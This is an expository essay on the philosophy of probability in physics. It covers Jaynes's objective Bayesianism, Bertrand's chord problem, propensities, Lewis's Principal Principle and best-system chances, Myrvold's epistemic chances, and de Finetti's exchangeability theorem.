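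In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) reports "little more than a loose philosophical agreement" with de Finetti. They disagreed about infinite sets, but their larger disagreement was over whether a person's information determines their probabilities. Jaynes imagined a robot that follows fixed rules, including one that it must assign the same plausibilities whenever it has the same knowledge. If the robot knows nothing that favours X over Z, swapping the labels leaves its knowledge unchanged, so it must give each a probability of 1/2. By this rule, the physicist with credence 0.1 has either made a mistake or has other information. Jaynes was willing to call such probabilities subjective, because they represent human information, but he also called them "completely objective" in the sense that nobody's personality or hopes affect them.

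### The case from physics

If a coin obeys Newton's laws, an exact description of how it leaves the thumb, together with the air and the table, implies whether it will land heads or tails. Given that description, the probability of heads is 1 or 0. Any probability in between must be based on an incomplete description, and on the credence reading, the missing part is what the person doesn't know. The same applies to a classical gas, as Maxwell's thought experiment about a demon that tracks individual molecules illustrates.

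This argument from determinism proves only that probabilities other than 0 and 1 are relative to an incomplete description. A frequentist can agree and treat the description as defining a collection of cases. The credence reading has an advantage when there is no natural collection. Laplace, for instance, gave odds of 11,000 to 1 that an estimate of Saturn's mass was within 1% of the truth. There is only one Saturn, and its mass did not vary from trial to trial. The odds describe how precisely the astronomical data determined that mass.

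If probabilities are credences, people with different evidence can assign different probabilities to the same outcome without either making an error. Caves and colleagues illustrate this with a die whose opposite faces add up to seven. One observer sees a 4 on the north face, so the top must be 1, 2, 5 or 6. Another sees a 1 on the east face, so the top must be 2, 3, 4 or 5. If each spreads credence evenly over the remaining cases, the first assigns a probability of 1/4 to a 1 on top, and the second assigns 0. If they share what they saw, only 2 and 5 remain possible, and each gets a probability of 1/2. Someone who also knew whether the manufacturer numbers its dice clockwise or counterclockwise could work out which number is on top.

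Reading probability as rational credence also gives Bob a reason, which Vervoort's definitions did not, to adopt Alice's probability when she phones him at the bus stop. If a probability is a rational expectation, Bob should base it on everything he knows, and he now knows that the bus is coming.

The "mind projection fallacy" is Jaynes's name for mistaking a feature of one's own knowledge for a feature of the world. "The probability of heads is one-half" can mean that a person has no reason to expect heads over tails, or that about half of a long series of tosses will be heads. *Honesty in Inference* (American Scientist, 2004), a review of Jaynes's book, explains that only the second meaning seems to describe the coin. Even that frequency depends on how the coin is tossed, and Jaynes's book shows how to toss it to bias the result.

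Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) popularised the idea with the example of a coin that you are told is biased, but not which way. Before the first toss, your credence in heads should be 1/2, even though 1/2 is the only long-run frequency you can rule out for this coin. The number therefore can't be the coin's own frequency of heads, although a frequentist could still interpret it as the frequency of heads across a collection of coins with different biases.

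The charge of fallacy is convincing for coins because everyone accepts that their motion is effectively deterministic, but applying it to quantum measurements assumes determinism, which is the point in dispute. Jaynes expected physicists to discover hidden causes behind quantum events within a century. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped create, instead allows that the laws of physics may contain uncertainty of their own. A person can then combine that uncertainty with ordinary ignorance to reach a single credence.

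### Where priors come from

Jaynes's treatment of the two sources applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence gives no reason to prefer one over another. The principle's weakness is that the answer can depend on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "X, Z in a steel case, Z in a brass case", X gets a probability of only 1/3. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a relative of Cox's theorem that does yield specific numbers, by counting the combinations of true and false statements that fit the premises. But those numbers also depend on which statements the premises distinguish.

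The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because their possible values can't be listed and counted. Suppose a physicist knows only that a particle's speed is below 10 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely, the probability that it is below 5 is 1/2. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if every energy is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. De Finetti made a similar point about temperature. Not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Similarly, a uniform prior is a definite opinion, and a prior that is uniform over speed is not uniform over energy.

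Bertrand's chord problem is the classic example, and its three answers follow from simple geometry. In a circle of radius $R$, an inscribed equilateral triangle has sides of length $\sqrt{3}R$. A chord at distance $d$ from the centre has length $2\sqrt{R^2 - d^2}$, so it is longer than the triangle's side exactly when $d < R/2$.

- **Random distance.** If $d$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $R$, the probability is 1/2.
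- **Random endpoints.** Put one corner of the triangle at the chord's first endpoint. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer only if its other end falls on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
- **Random midpoint.** The midpoint must fall inside a circle of radius $R/2$, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

In a 1973 paper, *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has one right answer. He pictured someone tossing long straws at the circle from a distance. The question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or exact position, so a solution should still work if any of these changes slightly. Two observers watching the same straws, with different circles in mind, would have the same information and should give the same answer.

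The endpoint method fails when the size changes. Suppose a second circle, half as wide, has the same centre as the first. If the method is right for the large circle, about 48% of the straws that cross both circles will form "long" chords in the small one, but the method gives 33% when applied to the small circle directly. The midpoint method gives consistent answers when the size changes but fails when the circle moves, because it puts too few straws near the centre. A tiny circle with a hundredth of the radius would be hit over sixty times as often halfway out as in the middle, a difference that tossing straws without aim couldn't produce.

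Only the random-distance method passes every test. Let $f(r)$ be the density of midpoints per unit area at distance $r$ from the centre. Invariance under rotation requires $f$ to depend on $r$ alone, and invariance under a change of size requires it to be proportional to $r^{q-2}$ for some positive $q$. Invariance under moving the circle requires $q = 1$. The fraction of chords with midpoints within distance $r$ of the centre is then $r/R$, which is 1/2 at $r = R/2$. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution very well.

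Nicholas Shackel replied in 2007 that Jaynes had solved a different problem, because Bertrand asked about chords and throwing straws is only one way to produce them. Alon Drory made the objection more precise in 2015, in *Failure and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups*. In one procedure, the experimenter throws darts and draws the chord whose midpoint is where each dart lands. If the thrower is aimless, the distribution of the darts should also not depend on the circle's orientation, size or position, and applying those symmetries to the darts gives 1/4. Another procedure gives 1/3. Jaynes's method works each time, but only after someone has decided what the symmetries apply to.

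Jaynes's method is still useful when people know enough about how a physical process works to identify its symmetries. Those symmetries can fix a prior, and experiments can check the predictions, but complete ignorance cannot fix a prior. For other kinds of information, such as the average energy of a gas, Jaynes used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known.

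### Credence and opinion

Even if the priors are partly a matter of choice, physics does not become a matter of opinion, because in practice shared evidence removes most of the disagreement. The two physicists with credences of 0.5 and 0.1 that the source is X agree on what each source would do, so by Bayes' theorem each result multiplies their odds by the same factor. After one spin is up along x, their credences are 0.67 and 0.18. After ten ups in a row, they are 0.999 and 0.991. A single down would reduce both to zero.

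A colleague who began at one in a million would still be at about 0.001 after ten ups, but would reach 0.999 after thirty. Someone who began at exactly zero would stay there. Coherence permits a credence of zero in X even for a person who thinks X possible. Caves and colleagues exclude it with a stricter rule against accepting bets that might lose and can't win. A person with credence zero in X would break this rule by giving away tickets on X.

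De Finetti thought much of ordinary statistics could be kept if it were treated as a search for conclusions that people with different priors can all accept. A method that rarely errs can still be wrong every time it reaches a particular conclusion. In de Finetti's example, an inspector receives only defective items and accepts every hundredth one. The inspector makes the wrong decision only 1% of the time, yet every accepted item is bad. One needs a prior to say how likely an accepted item is to be good.

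The credence reading also doesn't make facts depend on belief. If a third observer of the die reports a 5 on the south face, the top can't be 2 or 5, and the three reports together rule out every number, so someone has made a mistake or the die has moved. Laplace's confidence could be mistaken too. The same methods gave odds of about a million to one that an estimate of Jupiter's mass was within 1% of the true value, but the estimate was about 2% too low.

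Radium's half-life is harder to explain as a credence. De Finetti answered with a theorem that lets people treat the half-life as an unknown quantity they are learning about, even if they don't believe in physical chances. But suppose someone is 90% confident that the air in a room will gather in one corner tomorrow, and has adjusted every other credence to match. De Finetti can bet against this person and expect to win, but can't call the credence irrational. Jaynes can call it irrational if the available information really does fix a prior. Many physicists would want to say more simply that 90% is wrong because the air has almost no chance of gathering in the corner.

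## Chance, and accounts that mix physics with credence

Someone who says the air has almost no chance of gathering in the corner seems to be talking about the room, not about a collection of rooms or anyone's expectations. Some philosophers take such remarks literally and believe in physical chances for single cases. Others think probability starts with credence, but that the physics of the room can bring very different credences into agreement.

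### Propensities

Popper called a single-case physical probability a "propensity", meaning the strength of a physical situation's tendency to produce a given result. He argued for propensities in a 1959 paper, using an example with two dice. In the example, a loaded die lands six a quarter of the time, and someone makes a long series of throws with it but includes two or three throws of a fair die. Sixes make up a quarter of the series, yet the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is surely 1/6. A frequentist can reply that those throws belong in a different series. But then the conditions of a throw determine which series it belongs to, and Popper proposed attaching the probability directly to those conditions, which are present even if the die is thrown only once.

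This avoids some of the problems with finite frequencies. Even if only five nuclei of an isotope ever exist, each can have a chance of 1/2 of decaying within the hour.

Determinism is a serious problem for propensities. If a molecule's exact situation guarantees that it will hit the demon's shutter, the tendency to produce a hit has strength 1. Popper accepted this, and took the success of statistical mechanics as evidence that gases obey indeterministic laws. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, replies that the behaviour of gases is not evidence for indeterminism, because deterministic laws would produce all the spreading gas and melting ice anyone has seen, given certain starting states. A propensity theorist could attach the tendency to a rougher description, such as "a gas at this temperature", but would then have to choose among such descriptions, just as Joe had to choose among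 reference classes.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection in 1985, about the probability of an earlier event given a later one. Suppose a photon has a propensity of 0.8 to reach a half-silvered mirror, and a propensity of 0.5 to pass through if it gets there. Since it can't pass through without reaching the mirror, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1 that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through. But passing through happens later and can't influence whether the photon arrived. Humphreys concluded that the propensity to arrive is 0.8, not 1, even given that the photon later passes through, and so propensities don't obey the probability calculus.

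One way out is to deny that every conditional probability measures a tendency. At the moment of emission, the photon has a chance of 0.8 of arriving at the mirror and a chance of 0.4 of arriving and passing through. The conditional probability that it arrived, given that it passed through, is 1 because it is the ratio of two chances (0.4 to 0.4), and it does not imply that the later event tends to produce the earlier one. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives up the idea that probability in general means "tendency to produce". It also leaves open why the strengths of tendencies should obey Kolmogorov's axioms.

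### The Principal Principle

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), approached chance through its effect on credence. Let $C$ be the credences of a reasonable person before any evidence comes in, and let $X$ be the proposition that the chance of $A$ at time $t$ is $x$. Lewis's Principal Principle is that

$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x$$

for any evidence $E$ that is compatible with $X$ and admissible at $t$. Admissible evidence affects a reasonable person's credence in $A$ only by affecting their credence about its chance.

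Suppose you are sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon is fair. You then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. This might well make you doubt that the coin is fair, but if you remain sure, your credence in heads should stay at 0.5. If a reliable witness to the noon toss tells you how it landed, you should believe the witness whatever the chance was beforehand. Such evidence is called inadmissible. Usually people aren't sure of the chance, so they should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. In Lewis's example, someone has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35%, and 0.51 that it is 80%, so their credence in heads should be 0.62.

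Tolman's method and Joe's insurance tables both needed a principle to apply a number from a collection to a single case. The Principal Principle plays a similar role, with chance in place of frequency. It also explains why chances obey the axioms of probability, since reasonable credences obey them and chances must do the same. And it accounts for what is right in frequentism. If each of a thousand spins independently has a chance of 0.854 of being up, there is a very high chance that between 80% and 90% of them will be up. There is also a tiny chance that none will be, so Lewis refused to identify chance with frequency.

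Having credence 1/2 in heads is different from being sure that the chance of heads is 1/2. Myrvold illustrates this with two tosses of a coin. Someone sure that the chance is 1/2 has credence 1/4 in two heads. Someone who spreads credence evenly over all possible chances from 0 to 1 also has credence 1/2 in heads on the first toss, but has credence 1/3 in two heads, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

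Lewis didn't derive the Principal Principle from anything more basic, which is awkward for a propensity theorist. A nucleus's propensity to decay is a different fact from its decay, and it isn't obvious why the size of that propensity should determine how confident anyone is that the nucleus will decay. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis’s Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, finds the connection "utterly mysterious" and counts this as a strong reason to look for a different account of chance.

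### Chance in the best summary of history

Lewis's own later account starts from the complete record of everything that ever happens. Many systems of true statements describe parts of this record, and making a system more informative tends to make it less simple. On Lewis's view, the laws of nature are the regularities in the system that best balances simplicity and informativeness. A system may also include statements about chances, which count in its favor to the extent that they fit the actual history. The more probable the system makes that history, the better it fits.

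In a world that consists of 1,000 coin flips, 503 of them heads, in no discernible order, a full list of results would be perfectly informative but very long. The statement "Each flip has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads" is short. Replacing 1/2 with 0.503 would make the actual results more probable, but by less than 2%, which hardly justifies the extra digits. So the chance in this world is plausibly 1/2, although the frequency is 0.503. If there were 600 heads, the chance would be 0.6, because that value would make the results over 500 million times more probable than 1/2 would.

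The account shares frequentism's main commitment, that chances depend only on what actually happens. Dohrn (2021) explains in *Chance Debugged* that Lewis means the whole of history, including the future, so anyone who knew all of it could work out the chances without considering trials that never take place. But a best-system chance also applies to a single flip, and it can differ from the frequency. For example, the isotope with five nuclei could get its half-life from a simple law that covers all isotopes.

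Lewis had considered something like this in 1980 and rejected it. Suppose that half of the first 500 flips are heads, and that the best system for the whole world gives every flip a chance of 1/2. That system gives a chance of $(1/2)^{500}$, about 3 in $10^{151}$, that the remaining 500 flips are all heads. But if they were, the record would contain 750 heads, and a different system would be best. Under the Principal Principle, someone who is certain that the chance is 1/2 should therefore give that future a credence of about 3 in $10^{151}$, yet logic requires a credence of zero, because the chance would not be 1/2 if that future occurred.

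Lewis called this the "big bad bug", and in 1994 he proposed to fix it by changing the principle to $C(A \mid T) = P(A \mid T)$, where $T$ is the complete theory of chance and $P$ is the chance it assigns. The person's credence in $A$ given $T$ now has to match the chance of $A$ given $T$, which is zero for the run of heads. In ordinary cases the old and new principles give nearly the same number. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues against a long list of philosophers that there may have been no contradiction to fix. Loewer also notes that the argument for a contradiction works only if we add that the 1,000 flips are the world's entire history.

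Loewer thinks the best-system account can explain why chance should guide credence. A statement such as "the chance of heads is 1/2" is informative only to people who let it affect their expectations. Fit measures how well those people would do, so the rule of matching credence to chance is built into how the best system is selected. Someone who adopted the opposite rule, setting their credence in $A$ at one minus its "chance", would pick a mirror-image system as best and end up with the same credences as everyone else. This explains why someone who accepts a system as the best summary of the world should use its numbers. But people have to guess the best system from the part of history they have seen, and the account doesn't assure them that the rest will be similar. Loewer doesn't claim that it does, and accepts that a person who ignores chances can still be coherent.

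### Best-system chances in a deterministic world

Lewis agreed with Popper that a deterministic world has no chances except 0 and 1. Loewer argues that Lewis's own account implies otherwise. The philosopher David Albert bases classical statistical mechanics on three postulates: Newton's laws, a low-entropy beginning for the universe (the "Past Hypothesis"), and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning. The first two postulates allow a block of ice in warm water to grow, but adding the distribution makes melting overwhelmingly probable. It does much the same for the spreading of gases and the rest of thermodynamics. Because the distribution adds so much information and takes only one line to state, Loewer thinks it belongs in the best system and counts as a law. It doesn't conflict with determinism, since it concerns how the universe began and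 not what follows from a given beginning. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, also argue that chances of this general kind are compatible with determinism and fit Boltzmann's version of the theory.

Ismael has a more general argument that deterministic theories need probabilities. Nobody knows the exact state of the universe, and the laws alone don't determine how we should divide our expectations among the states it might be in. A comet travelling at nearly the speed of light could wreck an experiment before anyone saw it coming. The laws allow this, but physicists ignore it because it is improbable. Without probabilities, a theory would therefore make hardly any usable predictions, and hardly any result would count against it.

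Someone who accepts the credence reading can reply that each physicist supplies the missing probabilities as a prior. In *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, Ismael answers that ignorance can't be the source of the probabilities, because an even division of credence expresses ignorance only if the options were already equally probable. This is the familiar objection to the principle of indifference, but it is less effective against de Finetti, who never claimed that a prior expresses ignorance.

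The best-system account faces two objections. First, radium's half-life is supposed to explain why about half of a sample is gone after 1,600 years, but on this account the half-life is partly a summary of those decays. Loewer replies that the alternative, a law that somehow governs events, is a metaphor left over from theology. Second, Loewer admits that the account can't accommodate many people's strong intuition that the same history could have arisen from different chances.

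The other gap concerns the uniform distribution over the early microstates. Countless uneven distributions would predict melting ice just as well, and the uniform one's only advantage is simplicity. Something in the physics must therefore make the differences between these distributions irrelevant to the predictions.

### The method of arbitrary functions

The German physiologist Johannes von Kries in 1886, and later the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, studied how this can happen in games of chance. One example is a wheel with 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black. A croupier spins the wheel, and a fixed pointer shows the colour when it stops. The colour depends on the total angle the wheel turns. A density curve can represent a person's credence about that angle. The area under the curve over any range of angles is their credence that the angle falls in that range.

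Suppose the curve has a single peak. Each sector that passes the pointer takes a slice of the area beneath it, and the slices are alternately red and black. On the way up to the peak, every slice is at least as large as the one before, and on the way down every slice is at most as large. Because the colours alternate, almost all of the difference between red and black cancels, and what remains is no larger than the largest slice. That slice can't exceed the width of a sector times the height of the peak. So

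$$|P(\text{red}) - P(\text{black})| \le \text{sector width} \times \text{peak height}$$

and the probability of red differs from 1/2 by at most half that amount.

If we measure angles in turns, each sector is 1/36 wide. Suppose Alice spreads her credence evenly over a range of ten turns, say from 20 to 30, so that the height of her curve is 1/10. The product of width and height is 1/360, or about 0.003, so her probability for red must be within 0.0014 of 1/2. (With an even spread over exactly ten turns, it is exactly 1/2, but the bound holds for any single-peaked curve of this height.) Bob thinks the wheel will turn about 40 times, and his credence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four turns. His peak is also about 1/10 high, so he too must put red within 0.0014 of 1/2, even though he and Alice disagree widely about how far the wheel will turn.

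The name "method of arbitrary functions" is misleading, because some curves don't work. Charles is sure that the wheel will stop on red, within Alice's ten-turn range. His curve has 180 separate peaks, one over each red sector, and his probability for red is 1. Myrvold cites a theorem that covers such cases by measuring how much a curve wiggles, which is the total of all its rises and falls. The probability of red differs from 1/2 by at most a quarter of the sector width times this total. For a single peak, the total is twice the height, which gives the earlier bound. For Charles's curve, the total is 72 and the bound is 1/2, so the theorem doesn't restrict his probability.

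The wheel's motion flattens your credence distribution over its angle. Suppose there is no friction, and you know the starting position and that the speed is between 10 and 11 turns per minute. After one second, your uncertainty about the angle is 6°, less than the 10° width of a sector, so you can often predict the colour. After ten minutes, the uncertainty is ten full turns, and knowing the speed this precisely no longer helps you bet on red.

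With a wheel, the answer of 1/2 could also have come from the principle of indifference. Myrvold's 2021 book *Beyond Chance and Credence* has an example whose probabilities could not have come from that principle, which Robertson and Franklin (2024) describe in their review, *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*. A ball starts somewhere on a diagonal line and repeatedly moves vertically to a parabola, then horizontally back to the diagonal. If positions run from 0 to 1, and the parabola just reaches the top of the square, each round takes the ball from $x$ to $4x(1-x)$. After many rounds, smooth credences about the starting point all lead to nearly the same U-shaped curve. It gives a probability of about 20% to the tenth of the line nearest 0, and about 7% to the stretch from 0.3 to 0.4. The motion determines how much the probabilities of equal lengths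 differ. Very little initial uncertainty is needed, because a small error roughly doubles with each round, growing from one nanometre to about a metre in 30 rounds.

### Myrvold's epistemic chances

Poincaré called the initial curves "conventions", which doesn't explain what they represent. The American statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1973 that they are personal credences, and Myrvold builds on this suggestion. The definition of an epistemic chance has four ingredients:

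1. the set of credences about a system's initial state that a reasonable person could have, given the information available to people;
2. the system's actual dynamics, which turn each of these into credences about a later time;
3. a limited set of statements about that later time, typically those that a feasible measurement could check;
4. a tolerance $\varepsilon$, below which differences between probabilities don't matter.

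If every reasonable initial credence leads to a probability for statement $S$ within $\varepsilon$ of some number $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is the epistemic chance of $S$. For the wheel, with $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the epistemic chance of red is 1/2, provided that initial credences like Alice's and Bob's are reasonable and those like Charles's are not.

The definition of an epistemic chance uses the true dynamics, whether or not anyone knows them, so the chance isn't anyone's actual credence, and everybody could be wrong about its value. Myrvold imagines an oracle that knows the laws and can do any calculation, but doesn't know the system's actual state. People can wonder what credence the oracle would recommend to them, and they ought to adopt it if they find out. This gives epistemic chances their own version of the Principal Principle, which has a clear justification, because someone who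 rejected the oracle's advice would have later credences that didn't fit their earlier ones and the laws. People can also estimate an epistemic chance from experiments, just as they would a physical chance.

The idea gives a new role to the equilibrium densities that Gibbs used. Suppose Alice knows that an isolated gas was in the left half of its box an hour ago. Since the motion preserves phase-space volume, the microstates the gas could now be in still occupy only $(1/2)^N$ of the available volume. A density spread evenly over the available volume gives this set a probability of practically zero, although Alice knows the microstate is in it. The equilibrium density therefore can't be Alice's credence. It can't be a physical chance either, because the gas had no chance of ending up outside that set.

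Myrvold treats the equilibrium density as a surrogate for a person's true credences. After an hour, the microstates Alice considers possible form extremely thin filaments that run all through phase space. Any measurement a person could make is far too coarse to pick out the filaments, so Alice's true credences and the equilibrium density predict nearly the same results. The same holds for Bob, who thinks the gas started in the right half. Both can therefore use the simple equilibrium density for calculations, even though neither believes it. This kind of convergence is a theorem for the wheel, and for real gases Myrvold offers it as a plausible hypothesis, supported by physical arguments and simulations.

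### Reasonable people and feasible measurements

The restriction to certain measurements is unavoidable. In an isolated system, the dynamics never completely remove a disagreement, because anyone who could run the motion backwards would recover the initial credences intact. Alice is certain that the microstate came from the left half of the box, Bob is certain that it didn't, and they will still disagree about that in a million years. Epistemic chances exist only for statements that don't depend on such fine detail, so Maxwell's demon would have no use for them. But these chances depend only mildly on human abilities. Robertson and Franklin point out that the exact limits of our instruments matter little to the argument. A thermometer ten times more precise would still be far too coarse to detect the filaments.

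Deciding who counts as reasonable is harder. The person who is 90% confident that the air will gather in the corner tomorrow has coherent credences, but must put 90% of their credence on a tiny, intricately shaped set of present microstates, much as Charles does with the red sectors. Myrvold would call that unreasonable, because nobody has information of that kind and no known process prepares air in such a state. He accepts that this judgment depends on what the world is like. If a machine could reliably prepare such states, it would be reasonable to suspect that someone had used one.

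This protects the view from an objection that Loewer makes to Jaynes. If a rule of logic fixes the probabilities, they would be the same even in a world where entropy always fell, and people there would have to keep regarding what they saw every day as extremely improbable. On Myrvold's view, well-informed people in that world would have different credences. But his view depends partly on facts about which initial conditions nature tends to produce, and "tends to" sounds like another probability. The philosopher Michael Strevens has tried to use similar mathematics without any credences. Myrvold compares such attempts to getting "soup from a stone", because the method needs one probability distribution as an input to produce another. If he is right, the initial credences need a justification, but only one strong enough to exclude wildly jagged curves, which doesn't require deciding between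 Alice's and Bob's.

Myrvold's account faces a further difficulty because the laws work equally well in reverse. Suppose someone knows where the wheel started but not its speed. If their credences evolve for ten minutes and all the velocities are then reversed, the result is a coherent state of belief. A person in that state has no idea where the wheel is or how fast it is turning, but is certain that a particular mark will be at the pointer in ten minutes. Myrvold dismisses this as an odd thing to believe, since people have records of the past and nothing comparable for the future. Robertson and Franklin agree that it would be odd, but object that Myrvold assumes this difference between past and future instead of explaining it. They add that the theory shows why we should expect milk to mix with coffee, but not why it does. They would prefer the name "objectified credences" because credences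 remain the source of the probabilities.

The philosopher Carl Hoefer is more impressed by the objectivity of epistemic chances. In *Beyond Chance and Credence*, a review named after Myrvold's book, Hoefer (2024) considers them exactly as objective as the dynamics that produce them, but he questions how many probabilities they cover. Roulette wheels almost certainly have the right kind of dynamics, and dice probably do. Coin tosses may not, because different reasonable credences about how the coin leaves the thumb might still lead to different probabilities for heads. He doubts that the many ways people shuffle cards would qualify, or that the risks of car accidents and cancerous mutations would. A best-system theorist can find chances in all these cases, since the best-system account requires only a pattern in the events.

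Myrvold's theory best suits cases like the spreading gas. A radium nucleus, by contrast, has no exact initial state that determines when it will decay, unless a deterministic theory such as pilot-wave theory underlies quantum mechanics. Without such a state, there is no ignorance of it to combine with the dynamics. According to Hoefer, Myrvold allows that there may be basic physical chances in such cases. Anyone who accepts these chances still has to explain why a chance of 0.0004 should make us 0.04% confident that the nucleus will decay this year.

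## What repeated trials and measurements can establish

Physicists arrived at the probability of 0.0004 by counting decays, however we interpret it. Frequentists, Bayesians and believers in objective chance all accept such counts as evidence about probabilities, but they disagree about why, and about what a measured value with a margin of error means.

### The law of large numbers

Suppose an outcome has probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, and let $f$ be the share of trials that produce it. The weak law of large numbers states that for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

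$$P(|f - p| > \varepsilon) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The standard deviation of $f$, which measures how far $f$ typically falls from $p$, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin this is 0.005, so the share of heads has a probability of about 95% of being between 0.49 and 0.51. For a million tosses, it has the same probability of being between 0.499 and 0.501.

The theorem implies only that a large difference between the share of heads and $p$ is improbable, not that the share will settle at $p$. Nobody could learn from it what "improbable" means. *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate* therefore rejects as circular all definitions of probability as the number the share settles at.

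The law of large numbers also gives no reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another. If all $2^{10,000}$ possible sequences of 10,000 tosses are equally probable, those with 49% to 51% heads have about 95% of the total probability. If heads instead has a probability of 0.6 on each toss, the law still holds, but those sequences have almost none of the total probability, and the ones with 59% to 61% heads have about 96%.

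A stronger version of the law, in which the frequency in an infinite sequence of tosses converges to $p$ with probability 1, has the same problem. A limit also doesn't constrain any finite part of the sequence, since the first million tosses could all be tails without changing it.

The law is still useful for testing a probability that someone has already proposed. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 5,300 heads, which is six standard deviations above the expected number for a fair coin. A fair coin has a probability of about two in a billion of deviating at least this much in either direction. The better reason to doubt that the coin is fair is that a rival hypothesis fits the results much better. If heads had a probability of 0.53, the observed sequence would be over 60 million times more probable. By Kolmogorov's Principle B, we could reject fairness from the two-in-a-billion probability alone,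 because we can be practically certain that such an improbable event won't happen. But every exact sequence of 10,000 fair tosses is far less probable than that, including the sequences with 5,000 heads, and one of them has to occur. To get a probability that the coin is biased, we need Bayes' theorem and a prior.

### De Finetti on unknown probabilities

Physicists who count decays usually think they are measuring an unknown probability, much as they might measure an unknown mass. This is awkward for the credence reading, because a physicist's own credence isn't unknown in the way a mass is, and it would be odd to use a Geiger counter to find it out. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) hold the credence reading but accept this point in *Unknown Quantum States*. They call "unknown probability" an oxymoron and explain how de Finetti did without it in the early 1930s.

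De Finetti began with a person's credences about a whole series of trials. The credences are symmetric if the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. They are exchangeable if they would also stay symmetric however far the person extended the series.

Drawing two balls without replacement from a bag that contains one red and one black ball shows why the second condition matters. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, while red-red and black-black have probability 0. These credences are symmetric, but you cannot extend them to a third draw with the same two colours and keep them symmetric. Among any three draws, at least two must match, so if order makes no difference, each pair must have a probability of at least 1/3 of matching, but the first two draws have probability 0 of matching.

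De Finetti's theorem states that if a person's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable, their credence in any particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses has the form

$$P = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $w$ is a probability density on the numbers from 0 to 1. (It may also put some of its weight on single points.) The same $w$ works for every $n$ and $k$, and it is the only one that does.

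Someone who believes in chance would write the same formula. They would take $\theta$ to be the coin's unknown chance of heads, $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ to be the chance of the sequence, and $w$ to describe how their credence is spread over the possible chances. De Finetti proved that someone who has never thought about chances, and judges only that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, will reason *as if* there were an unknown chance. This person can take $\theta$ to be the share of heads in an extremely long series of tosses, and it makes sense to be ignorant of that share.

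For example, let $w$ be uniform, so that every value of $\theta$ has the same density. Now suppose 100 tosses give 70 heads. By the rule for conditional probability, the credence in heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{71}(1-\theta)^{30}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{70}(1-\theta)^{30}\,d\theta} = \frac{71}{102} \approx 0.696$$

In general, after seeing $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the person's credence in heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. They had credences about 101 tosses, saw 100 of them, and worked out what their credences implied about the last one, without ever estimating a "true" probability.

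As in Myrvold's example of two tosses, this kind of learning is possible only because the tosses are not independent in the person's credences. The believer in chance calls them "independent tosses with an unknown chance," but in terms of credence, each result is evidence about the next.

The uniform prior is only one choice. Suppose Alice uses it, but Bob thinks most coins are close to fair. His $w$ is proportional to $\theta^{49}(1-\theta)^{49}$, a bell-shaped curve around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If 70% of the tosses come up heads, their credences in heads on the next toss change as follows.

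| Results so far | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.600 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.682 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.698 |

After 100 tosses they still disagree noticeably, but after 10,000 they differ by 0.002. On de Finetti's view, this agreement is what physicists achieve when they "measure" a probability. Caves and colleagues prove a similar theorem for quantum states. Agreement requires only that everyone judges the trials exchangeable and that nobody has ruled out the values near the observed frequency. Charles is certain that the coin is fair, so he will stay at 1/2 however many tosses he sees.

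### Why treat trials as exchangeable?

Caves and colleagues emphasise that exchangeability is a judgment, which a person makes when they have no reason to expect any difference between one trial and the next. This assumption is stronger than it may sound. Suppose 100 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Someone with a uniform prior who is fully committed to exchangeability must give heads a credence of 51/102, or 1/2, on the next toss, because only the totals count. Most people would expect the pattern to continue, but they can do so coherently only if they gave some credence from the start to the possibility that order matters.

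To make this judgment, physicists check whether a detector's count rate drifts during the day, and whether one decay makes another more likely soon afterwards. They know of nothing that distinguishes one radium-226 nucleus from another, and old nuclei seem to decay at the same rate as new ones. A believer in chance will say that these findings are evidence of equal, independent chances, and that those chances make exchangeability reasonable. De Finetti would say that the findings are more results, which a person interprets with further credences. But those credences rest on similar judgments about other trials, and no amount of data can justify all those judgments at once.

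This is the old problem of induction, and rival interpretations face it too. Vervoort's definition of probability requires experimenters to repeat a trial "under the same conditions", and someone has to decide which conditions count. A believer in chance has to assume that tomorrow's nuclei will have the same chance of decaying as today's.

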